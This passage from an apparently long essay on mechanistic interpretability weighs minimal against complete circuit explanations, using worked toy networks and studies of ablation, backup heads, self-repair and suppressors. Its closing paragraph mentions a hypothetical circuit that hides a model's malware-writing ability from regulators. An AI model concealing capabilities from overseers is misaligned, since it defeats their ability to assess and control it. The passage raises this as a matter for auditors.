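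The benchmark's main comparison is also limited because it treats attention heads and perceptrons as units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD too, but notes that these units are much larger than the ones in its other experiments. A perceptron can contain thousands of neurons, and keeping or dropping it as a whole doesn't require identifying which of them matter.

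### Which effects are small depends on the ablation

A cutoff requires effect sizes, and these depend on how the researcher removes a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to alter components, connections or whole paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activity
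- whether to do this at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

The paper compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way. It concludes that the ablation helps determine both a circuit's score and which task the circuit has to perform.

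The value substituted for a removed connection also affects circuit size. When Conmy and colleagues ran a version of ACDC that maximised the margin on the Python task at τ = 0.067, it kept 98 connections with values from corrupted inputs and 177 with zeros. The larger circuit was also much less accurate. But no replacement value seems to be best for every network. On two small transformers whose algorithms were known in advance, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with values from corrupted inputs.

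For example, suppose that ten of the invented network's twenty weak components respond to which name occurs twice, while the other ten slightly favour "Anna" over "Paul" in any sentence. Setting any of the twenty to zero lowers the margin by 0.01. The researcher could instead replace a component's value with the one it takes when the two names are exchanged. Each of the first ten favours "Paul" by 0.01 in that sentence, so replacing one of them lowers the margin by 0.02, while replacing one of the other ten changes nothing. A cutoff of 0.015 therefore drops all twenty components if the researcher uses zeros, but keeps the first ten if the values come from the other sentence.

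Both results are valid. Using values from the other sentence helps explain why the network prefers "Anna" in this sentence rather than "Paul", which it would prefer if the names were exchanged. A general bias toward "Anna" isn't part of that explanation. So the replacement input works much like the contrast in Craver and Kaplan's account of relevance. Mueller and colleagues similarly write that if the altered sentence contains a random name, the name-selection task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. Two studies that use different replacement inputs may therefore be explaining different things, so we shouldn't expect their circuits to match.

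Some of the six choices can't be defended this way. For example, whether a researcher removes a whole head or each of its connections usually has little to do with what they want explained. If that choice changes the score a lot, there is reason to trust the score less.

Later work has made scores easier to compare but has not settled which ablation is right. Mueller and colleagues pair every test sentence with a fixed altered sentence, so all methods use the same contrast. They also tried three replacement values with a simpler gradient method. For name selection in GPT-2 small, values from the altered sentence gave a CMD of 0.03, averages gave 0.29, and constants chosen to do as little damage as possible gave 0.30. But their benchmark tests every circuit by substituting values from altered sentences, so it favours circuits found in the same way, as they acknowledge.

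A stricter approach, causal scrubbing, tests separate paths from input to output instead of whole components. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this approach is often impractical.

### Training networks that need fewer components

Researchers can also reduce the number of weak contributors by choosing better units or by training a different kind of network. Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) take the first approach, tracing a model's behaviour through learned features that replace its multilayer perceptrons, and they work on large deployed models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue that such methods get readable circuits by treating some complex, partly understood computations as single steps. The circuits may then reflect the chosen features as well as the model's mechanism. Gao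 and colleagues also say that attribution graphs don't fully explain where attention heads attend, and that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt to keep it readable.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the second route. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron had few connections, which left less room to spread a computation over many weak components. The study's components were very small, such as single neurons and single channels of an attention head.

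Gao and colleagues found circuits by training a mask that keeps or removes each component, rather than by setting a minimum effect size. They trained the mask to minimize both the circuit's errors and its size. They then chose the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. This method limits the total loss and lets them select components together. At every performance level they tried, its circuits were much smaller than those found by ranking components by their estimated individual effects.

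They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In a sparse model, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted Python code equally well. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections:

1. In the first perceptron, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another indicates whether it is single or double.
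2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, which raises the score of the matching mark.

The search for the smallest sufficient circuit follows the minimality norm, but sparse training also makes the completeness norm easier to satisfy. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which are in the circuit. A researcher could examine the other 32 one at a time, which would be impractical in an ordinary transformer.

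Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error. They confirmed this on the complete model, and found that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new failure is better evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score on familiar inputs.

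Gao and colleagues still had some difficulty with weak components. Their diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 components and 4 connections, but they left 59 other components out of their description. In a few cases they also removed components that looked redundant and scaled up the ones that remained. Scaling up the remaining components this way treats a group as a single component with the group's total effect, much as Strevens's account allows for the twenty weak components. Gao and colleagues warn that it can hide other things the removed components do.

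They also rescaled each circuit's final scores before measuring its performance, and said it was unclear whether this was justified. Rescaling can hide the accumulated loss from leaving out many weak components. In the invented network with 200 weak components, multiplying the scores from A, B, C and S by 1.65 would restore the full margin of 5.1, even though the circuit lacks the components that produced 39% of it. The loss would show only on sentences where the weak components contributed a different share of the margin.

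Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it less capable. Larger models achieve a better balance between small circuits and capability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most advanced models.

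A sparse model could still help explain an ordinary one if both used the same mechanism. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. This suggests that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways. But the bridges translate activity, not connections, so the ordinary model may still use many weak components to do what the sparse one does with twelve.

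## Backups, suppressors and rival minimal circuits

When a researcher removes one component of a network, others may change what they do. Removing a component that normally produces most of a behavior can therefore have a small measured effect, and a component that contributes nothing in the intact network can become important after the removal. A cutoff on effect size can be misleading in these cases because a small effect doesn't show that a component does little.

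### A backup in the invented network

Suppose the 24-component network (A +2.0, B +1.0, C +0.5, twenty weak components +0.01 each, S −0.4) also has a backup, R. R adds nothing to the margin while A works, but adds 1.5 once we remove A.

| Removed | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 0 |
| A | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| R | 3.3 | 0 |
| A and R | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Removing A now has an effect of only 0.5, the same as removing C, although A supplies four times as much. Removing R has less effect than removing any of the weak components, so any cutoff based on single removals excludes it. But the effect of removing A and R together is four times the sum of their separate effects.

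The completeness test can show that the circuit omits R, because it removes the same components from the circuit and the whole network. When the network had no R, the circuit {A, B, C} scored 0.2 whichever components the researcher removed. With R in the network, removing A leaves 1.5 in the circuit and 2.8 in the network, so the score rises to the difference, 1.3. Adding R to the circuit brings the score back to 0.2.

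Whether the completeness norm requires including R depends on how one applies it. In the intact network, removing R changes nothing and R is inactive on every sentence, so it fails both of Craver's original experiments and his rule counts it as irrelevant. His later example of the kidneys doesn't change this, because both kidneys normally work, while R is more like a spare generator. But his ideally complete description covers how a system behaves under laboratory conditions, so it would include R. The on/off criterion used earlier also includes R, because when A is off, the margin is 2.8 with R and 1.3 without it. Kohár and Krickel's procedure leaves R out of an explanation of why the margin is at least 2, because R's absence isn't common to all the alternatives. The margin also falls below 2 with R in place when B and C are off.

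For Strevens, R raises the problem that Hall described. The premises "R supplies 1.5 whenever A is off" and "B supplies 1.0" guarantee a margin of at least 2.1 whatever A does, provided that A is always either fully on or fully off and S subtracts at most 0.4. Both premises are true and neither can be dropped, so R looks like a difference-maker. Strevens can reply that the derivation doesn't follow the actual causal process, and this reply works here because R contributes exactly zero to the output.

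A very short proof justifies omitting R from a minimal-model explanation. Every network with a working A and the same other components has a margin of 3.3, regardless of what R would do if A failed.

All of this changes if the question is why the margin stays at 2 or above no matter which single component you remove. Without R, removing A would leave a margin of 1.3, so all three norms require an explanation of this robustness to mention R.

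### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

R is hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues found real backups while studying name selection. When they removed all three heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They selected the eight with the most direct influence on the output and called them backups.

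Before the removal, four of these eight heads resembled the heads they later replaced, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two tended to copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The circuit's list of backups was cut off at eight, so it may be incomplete.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) measured the takeover on another set of sentences. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 (11%), while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

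Unlike R, these backups contribute even in the intact model. Together they supply 0.57, more than a fifth of the margin. Strevens therefore can't exclude them for having no causal influence, and the completeness norm gives a reason to include them even if nobody ever damages the model.

Gong and colleagues also explain why ordinary searches can miss a backup. They construct a case in which a backup and a useless component have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when removed from the intact network, so no score calculated from those three measurements can distinguish them. In the invented network, R would look just like a component that always outputs zero.

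Their solution is to measure each head twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

R's growth is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 when A is the main component. B's is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, because B matters equally in both cases. (Gong and colleagues use the size of the effect on all the model's predictions, not just the margin.)

When heads in GPT-2 small were ranked by growth after the main heads were removed, a documented backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. The best score from the intact model gave 67%. To test whether any similar damage would produce the same ranking, 5,000 random sets of three heads were searched for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much. When these sets were removed instead of the main heads, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

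They then tested whether the heads with the most growth would repair an incomplete circuit. They calculated their version of the completeness score, for which lower is better, by removing only the three main heads.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| The documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Without backups, plus the eight heads with the most growth | 0.24 |
| Without backups, plus the eight with the largest effects after the removal | 0.18 |
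| Without backups, plus eight random heads | 0.50 |

Heads chosen for their large effects after the removal scored best, but many of them were probably important all along. Knocking them out together with the main heads gave a margin 1.71 away from the one produced by knocking out the documented backups. The heads whose effects grew most came within 0.99. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, which seems generous, since 0.99 is more than a third of the intact margin and eight random heads came within 1.24. The match was better on the model's full predictions. A low incompleteness score is therefore evidence that a circuit responds correctly to one kind of damage, but weak evidence that it contains the right heads.

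Evidence from other settings is more modest. Across four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, heads with more growth tended to do more of the measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average agreement was weak (0.12). In eight other language models, adding the selected heads to an induction circuit always helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also requires the researcher to know the main components already, so it can only complete a partly known circuit.

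### Self-repair on ordinary text

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared two quantities. One is a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. The other is the change in that score when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text:

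self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts have repaired the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In the invented network, the same calculation on the margin shows that other parts repair 1.5 of the 2.0 that A supplies.

Self-repair appeared in many heads in the later layers of every model family, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head.

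Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing its scores, the network divides the final state by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the correct token has a score of 15 and the rest of the state grows by 2%, the score rises by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure only roughly indicative.

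Nobody would call this division a backup component. It matters less for a margin than for a single score, because it rescales the scores of both names. A 2% increase in both adds only about 0.07 to a margin of 3.3. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling in name selection by holding the divisor fixed. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth and became easier to distinguish from other heads, so rescaling doesn't explain the takeover in that task.

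Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron reacts to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, a model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons tend to help on different texts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A circuit that covers a wide range of text would therefore need many neurons that rarely matter.

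Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if the network fully repairs its loss. The invented network suggests that this question combines two contrasts. A supplies 2.0 of the actual margin, so it plays a large part in producing the behaviour. However, the actual network's margin is only 0.5 higher than that of a network without A. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who reports only the second will underestimate A's role.

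They also argue that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides the main ones. It can still cause a researcher to mistakenly include or exclude weak contributors, which are borderline by definition.

It is unclear why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to detect that the job is needed does it and signals that it is done. In support, they report that the GPT-2 backups sometimes copy names when an undamaged model processes ordinary text. But the heads behind induction don't seem to have backups, so the suggestion can't be right for every task.

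Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Craver and colleagues' revised test of relevance excludes such interventions. But if a backup head also copies names on ordinary text, "backup" describes only its role in one task. A complete account of how GPT-2 small copies names in general would need to include it as a regular component.

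### Suppressors and equal errors

Suppressors cause a different problem, even if no component reacts to another's removal. In the original 24-component network, the circuit {A, B, C} overshoots the margin of 3.3 by 0.2, and {A, B, C, S} falls short of it by 0.2. The two circuits are equally faithful, so we can't use faithfulness to decide whether S belongs in the circuit, even though S has a larger effect than all twenty weak components combined.

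The circuit without S misses by only 0.2 because it also omits the weak components, which offset half of S's effect. A researcher who wants a small, faithful circuit has no reason to add S, and may do better without it. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, without suppressors or backups, was closer to the model's margin than their full one. Some search methods look only for components that promote the right answer, so they would never find S. When Shi and colleagues removed more and more connections from the full circuit, its faithfulness didn't fall steadily, which they link to the suppressors.

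On sentences about two names, a head that lowers the score of the right name looks like a defect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of GPT-2 small's two suppressors on ordinary web text and found that it usually prevents mistakes. They describe its operation in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
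2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

A test of this account removed everything the head does except these steps, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. In name selection, the correct name has also appeared earlier in the text, so the same operation makes the model less likely to predict it.

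A suppressor can take part in self-repair because it has less to suppress when the heads that copy a name stop predicting it. McDougall and colleagues found that the two suppressors accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the three main heads were removed. They also found such suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation of self-repair.

Suppose S works this way, always subtracting a fifth of what A supplies. Removing A from the network without R then leaves 1.7 instead of 1.3, because S stops subtracting its 0.4. A's measured effect falls from 2.0 to 1.6, even though no other component has replaced A's contribution.

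The dependence also makes it possible to choose between the two circuits. On a sentence where A supplies 4.0 and everything else except S stays the same, S subtracts 0.8:

| | A supplies 2.0 | A supplies 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| {A, B, C} | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| {A, B, C, S} | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The error of {A, B, C} grows from 0.2 to 0.6, while the error of {A, B, C, S} stays at 0.2. The first circuit was accurate only because of the particular numbers on one sentence. So an explanation of how the margin varies should include a suppressor, even where it seems optional for explaining the average.

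### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The two circuits with equal errors are a mild case of a general problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check a vast number of candidate explanations. Their main example was a network that had learned XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

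They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one alone, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates fitted together. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

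In the algorithm-first search, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's value with its value on another input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas on this network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activity is a matter of degree. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 0.7.

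As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because in these experiments Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

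Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. Even a small circuit can have many interpretations, and one of the twelve sparsest circuits in another XOR network had 24. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A perfect circuit only has to give the right output, so it may contain useless parts. Adding another useless part produces a new perfect circuit. The original 24-component network has over 7 million circuits with a margin of at least 2 when everything else is set to zero. All of them contain A, and A alone is enough to reach that margin. Some differences in the algorithm-first search are also only differences in labelling. In a worked example, two of the four formulas that fitted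 use the same pair of neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its negation.

Removing the unnecessary parts of a network can lead to more than one circuit. The XOR network that Hadad and colleagues use to compare notions of minimality has 16 faithful circuits. Five of them are subset-minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller faithful circuit. These are {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. {v₁} is the smallest, but the four pairs can't be ranked by size.

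It is also uncertain how far the results apply to language models, which are much larger and have to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were as narrow as those in their small networks. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why, which seems fair given how quickly the counts grew.

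### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a defect. If an explanation only has to support good predictions and successful interventions, several may be adequate. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. For people who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component left out.

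Strevens allows the same event to have more than one complete explanation. In the original 24-component network, for example, the kernels {A, B} and {A, C} each explain a margin of at least 2. Méloux and colleagues would call these kernels incompatible, because their definition covers any two explanations that have the same goal and simplify in the same way but name different components or algorithms. That definition is too broad here, since A, B and C all make the contributions described in the kernels and a researcher can therefore accept both.

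Under the completeness norm, {A, B} and {A, C} are partial descriptions of one mechanism. Once the researcher has fixed the contrast and the units, there is only one list of everything relevant. This is an advantage if uniqueness matters, but it doesn't help with the logic gates. A complete list of neurons and connections doesn't determine whether to interpret a neuron as AND or OR, and neither may be quite right for a neuron whose value of 0.5 affects the next layer differently from 0 or 1.

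It is therefore reasonable to accept several explanations when all of them are true of the network, but not to accept every circuit that passes a test. Running only B, C, R and the twenty weak components removes A, which causes the backup R to contribute 1.5, so this circuit's margin is 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 3.2. That is within 0.1 of the whole network's margin, closer than {A, B, C} comes. Yet R contributes nothing in the intact network, where A contributes more than any other component.

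Strevens doesn't have to count this circuit as a kernel, since R has no influence on the actual margin. A researcher can also detect the mistake by running the circuit with R held at zero, its value in the intact network. The circuit's margin then drops from 3.2 to 1.7, while that of {A, B, C} is still 3.5.

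## Whether the right norm depends on the purpose

People study circuits to learn how a network solves a task, to change what it does, or to be sure that it will never do something dangerous. Explanatory pluralists think that different aims call for different explanations, and that neither completeness nor minimality is the right norm in every case.

Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network into parts depends largely on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a program trained to break a network's activity into features. Depending on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrow ones. Many researchers consider this a defect because they assume that a network has a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues reject that assumption and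 would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

Their argument concerns which parts to recognise, not how many to mention. To extend it to weak components, a pluralist has to show that different uses of a circuit require different amounts of detail.

### The explanatory virtues framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the properties that make one explanation better than another. They call these properties explanatory virtues and consider three of them the most important:

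- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
- Fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was devised.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change would give a better balance between fit and complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention circuit completeness and circuit minimality as tests that encourage simplicity, not as virtues, and note that the two can conflict. Minimality fits the description "encourages simplicity" better, since researchers usually improve a circuit's completeness score by adding components, such as backups.

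They also discuss an extremely detailed explanation, a record of every number a network computes on a given input. They accept it as valid and accurate but not as good, because it is very long and predicts nothing new. Craver and Kaplan could partly agree, since much of the record would be irrelevant to any particular contrast.

Their formula for being hard to vary can be applied to weak components:

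score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Take the invented network (A +2.0, B +1.0, C +0.5, twenty weak components +0.01 each, S −0.4). Suppose the margin follows a bell curve across sentences, with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that describing one contribution takes 10 bits. An explanation that includes only A, B, C and S predicts 3.1, and this error requires about 2.9 extra bits per sentence on average. Stating the weak components' total takes 10 bits once, so it saves bits overall if there are four or more sentences. Listing all twenty would take 200 bits and fit these sentences no better. The formula therefore favours stating the total, as Strevens's account does.

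Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weigh explanatory virtues differently for different uses. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the virtues are signs that an explanation is true. (Kaplan and Craver, by contrast, regard the advantages of abstract models as practical.) If simplicity makes an explanation more likely to be true, it does so for every user. And once a researcher has measured a weak component's effect, they have little need to use simplicity as evidence about it. An argument for applying different norms to different uses therefore has to rest on what those uses require.

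### Understanding the algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat an algorithm as a simplified causal model of a network. Each variable in the algorithm stands for a group of neurons, and changing the group must have the same effect as changing the variable. One of their examples is a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Its algorithm has three steps:

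1. Check whether the first two inputs are equal.
2. Check whether the last two inputs are equal.
3. Check whether both checks gave the same answer.

Neurons in the first hidden layer carry out steps 1 and 2, and the output gives the result of step 3. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer, even though every signal must pass through it to reach the output. A correct account of an algorithm can therefore omit components the network needs. But we can't use that account to predict what would happen if one neuron in the omitted layer changed.

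Someone who wants to understand how a network selects a name usually loses little by leaving out the weak components. The explanation will not give the exact margin or cover the occasional sentence where weak contributions decide the outcome. Including the components would be worse, because twenty small effects with no known function would make the main steps harder to see. The exception is a group of weak components that together perform a step of the algorithm. The later perceptrons in GPT-2 small may be such a group, since removing them all makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one.

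### Changing the behaviour

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, imagine a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. If medical guidelines then changed, for instance on unusual symptoms in women or people with diabetes, developers who know the circuit could adjust or remove only the relevant components instead of retraining the whole model.

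How much an engineer needs to know depends on the change they want to make. They can raise the invented network's margin by 1.0 just by increasing A's output by half, as long as the other components' outputs don't change in response. Stopping the network from preferring "Anna" is harder. The table gives the margin after several removals, with and without the backup R, which adds 1.5 when A is off.

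| Removed | Margin without R in the network | Margin with R in the network |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| A, B, C and S | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| A, B, C, S and all twenty weak components | 0 | 1.5 |

Without R, removing A, B and C makes the network prefer "Paul". But if the engineer also removes S, the weak components are enough to make it prefer "Anna" again. The circuit {A, B, C, S} is 94% faithful, but deleting it leaves the behaviour in place, though much weaker. An engineer whose explanation left out the weak components would not expect this.

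Including the extra components is also risky, because each one that the engineer edits may serve other tasks, and the edit could damage performance on those. If the network had a backup, even a list of all 24 components would not be enough.

### Ruling out other pathways

An auditor wants assurance that no pathway outside the circuit can produce the behaviour, even on rare inputs. Leaving out weak components is most dangerous for this purpose, because a component that is weak on ordinary sentences may be strong on unusual ones. Listing each weak component with its measured effect doesn't remove this risk, because the measurements cover only the tested inputs.

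An upper bound on the combined effect of all the components outside the circuit would be more useful. If the auditor can prove that none of the twenty weak components adds more than 0.05 on any permitted input, then together they can add at most 1.0. In the network without R, the weak components therefore can't produce a margin of 2 on their own, though they might still produce a slight preference for "Anna". The auditor needs no other information about them.

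Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs, a method that could provide guarantees of this general kind. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but would take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation makes the calculation much shorter while keeping the guaranteed minimum close to the true accuracy. The guarantee is valid only if it allows for the worst effect that any unexplained component could have. Omitting weak components therefore tends to lower the guaranteed minimum, while including them makes the calculation longer.

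The method has two limitations for an auditor. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, and the guarantee covers only average accuracy over a distribution of inputs. A guaranteed accuracy of 99.9% still allows an error on one input in a thousand, and those errors could all fall on the rare inputs that worry the auditor.

### What a claim to a minimal circuit should show

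Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines for checking interpretability results, and to revise them as the field learns more. Their example is a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. A language model checks the written explanation for evidence of each item. The circuit should be small, and both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Interventions should confirm the result, which should also hold on new data and fail on suitable controls, such as a network with shuffled weights. The researcher should also try different random seeds and different ways of breaking ties when removing components.

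A sample explanation of a name-selection circuit satisfied eight of the ten items but failed on seeds and ties. Ties matter a great deal for weak components because the order of testing can determine which of several identical components a search keeps, as it did in the invented network. Anyone who then reports only one search presents a result of the testing order as a fact about the mechanism.

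Lan and colleagues also propose that researchers decide in advance how much performance a circuit may lose when they remove components, so that they can't choose a tolerance after seeing which components it excludes. But the proposal doesn't specify a tolerance, and one that is reasonable for a textbook account could be far too generous for an audit. Elsewhere they advise testing a circuit under several patterns of ablation, because a network may have redundant pathways. None of the ten items on their checklist requires this, so a circuit could pass them all and still give an auditor little assurance. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist doesn't make a study correct.

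Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with what each kind of evidence can establish. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

- Specify the explanandum precisely, and treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- Show that the network uses a piece of information, not just that its activity contains it.
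- Find out what a component does, not just that changing it affects the behaviour.
- Work out how the components' roles depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the choice of unit.

An experiment on zebra finches illustrates the third principle. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The immediate effect came from the disturbance to other circuits, so it didn't reveal what the region does. Similarly, if removing a component lowers the margin by 0.01, we know that it matters slightly, but not what it does. A list of the twenty weak components and their effects would include the relevant parts, as the completeness norm requires, but it wouldn't satisfy this principle. A researcher would also have to propose an operation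 for each component and test predictions about what else altering it should change.

The fifth principle gives a reason to leave components out. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. A component that changes while the algorithm stays the same probably doesn't belong in a description of the algorithm. But an engineer or auditor is responsible for one network and can't ignore a component just because another network lacks it. This difference in purpose supports the pluralists, although Hu and colleagues give no rule for how small an effect a researcher may ignore.

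### Does purpose only choose the question?

Craver and Woodward allow our interests to determine what we want to explain, but hold that what is relevant to explaining it is then an objective matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has one ideal explanation, in terms of the structures the network has learned. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps, and not only its output, match the network's. This requirement excludes a circuit that reaches nearly the right margin only because removing A has activated R, whatever anyone wants to use the circuit for. But it doesn't determine how much of the ideal explanation a person should report.

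A dispute that Lan and colleagues describe is further evidence against the idea that purpose settles everything. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task, and a third found that both were partly right and reconciled them. Calling each account correct for its own purpose would have been a mistake, because it would have left the contradiction unresolved.

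The three uses can be restated as three questions about the invented network without R:

| Use | Question | Role of the weak components in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Why does the network prefer "Anna"? | None |
| Changing | Why does it still prefer "Anna" without A, B, C and S? | Their total of 0.2 is the whole explanation |
| Auditing | Why can't the margin reach 2 without the strong components? | A limit on their total is enough |

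None of these answers depends on who is asking. A student who asked the engineer's question would need the weak components too. The same approach works for C, over which the two norms disagree, because people with different purposes are asking different questions. A and B are enough to explain why the margin is at least 2, so someone who wants only a sufficient reason can omit C. Someone who wants to bring the margin below 2 without touching A needs to know about C, because removing B alone isn't enough.

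Choosing the question can still require more than causal knowledge. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the last withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. An auditor who looked for "circuits that conceal information" would treat all three alike, although only the first is clearly a reason for alarm.

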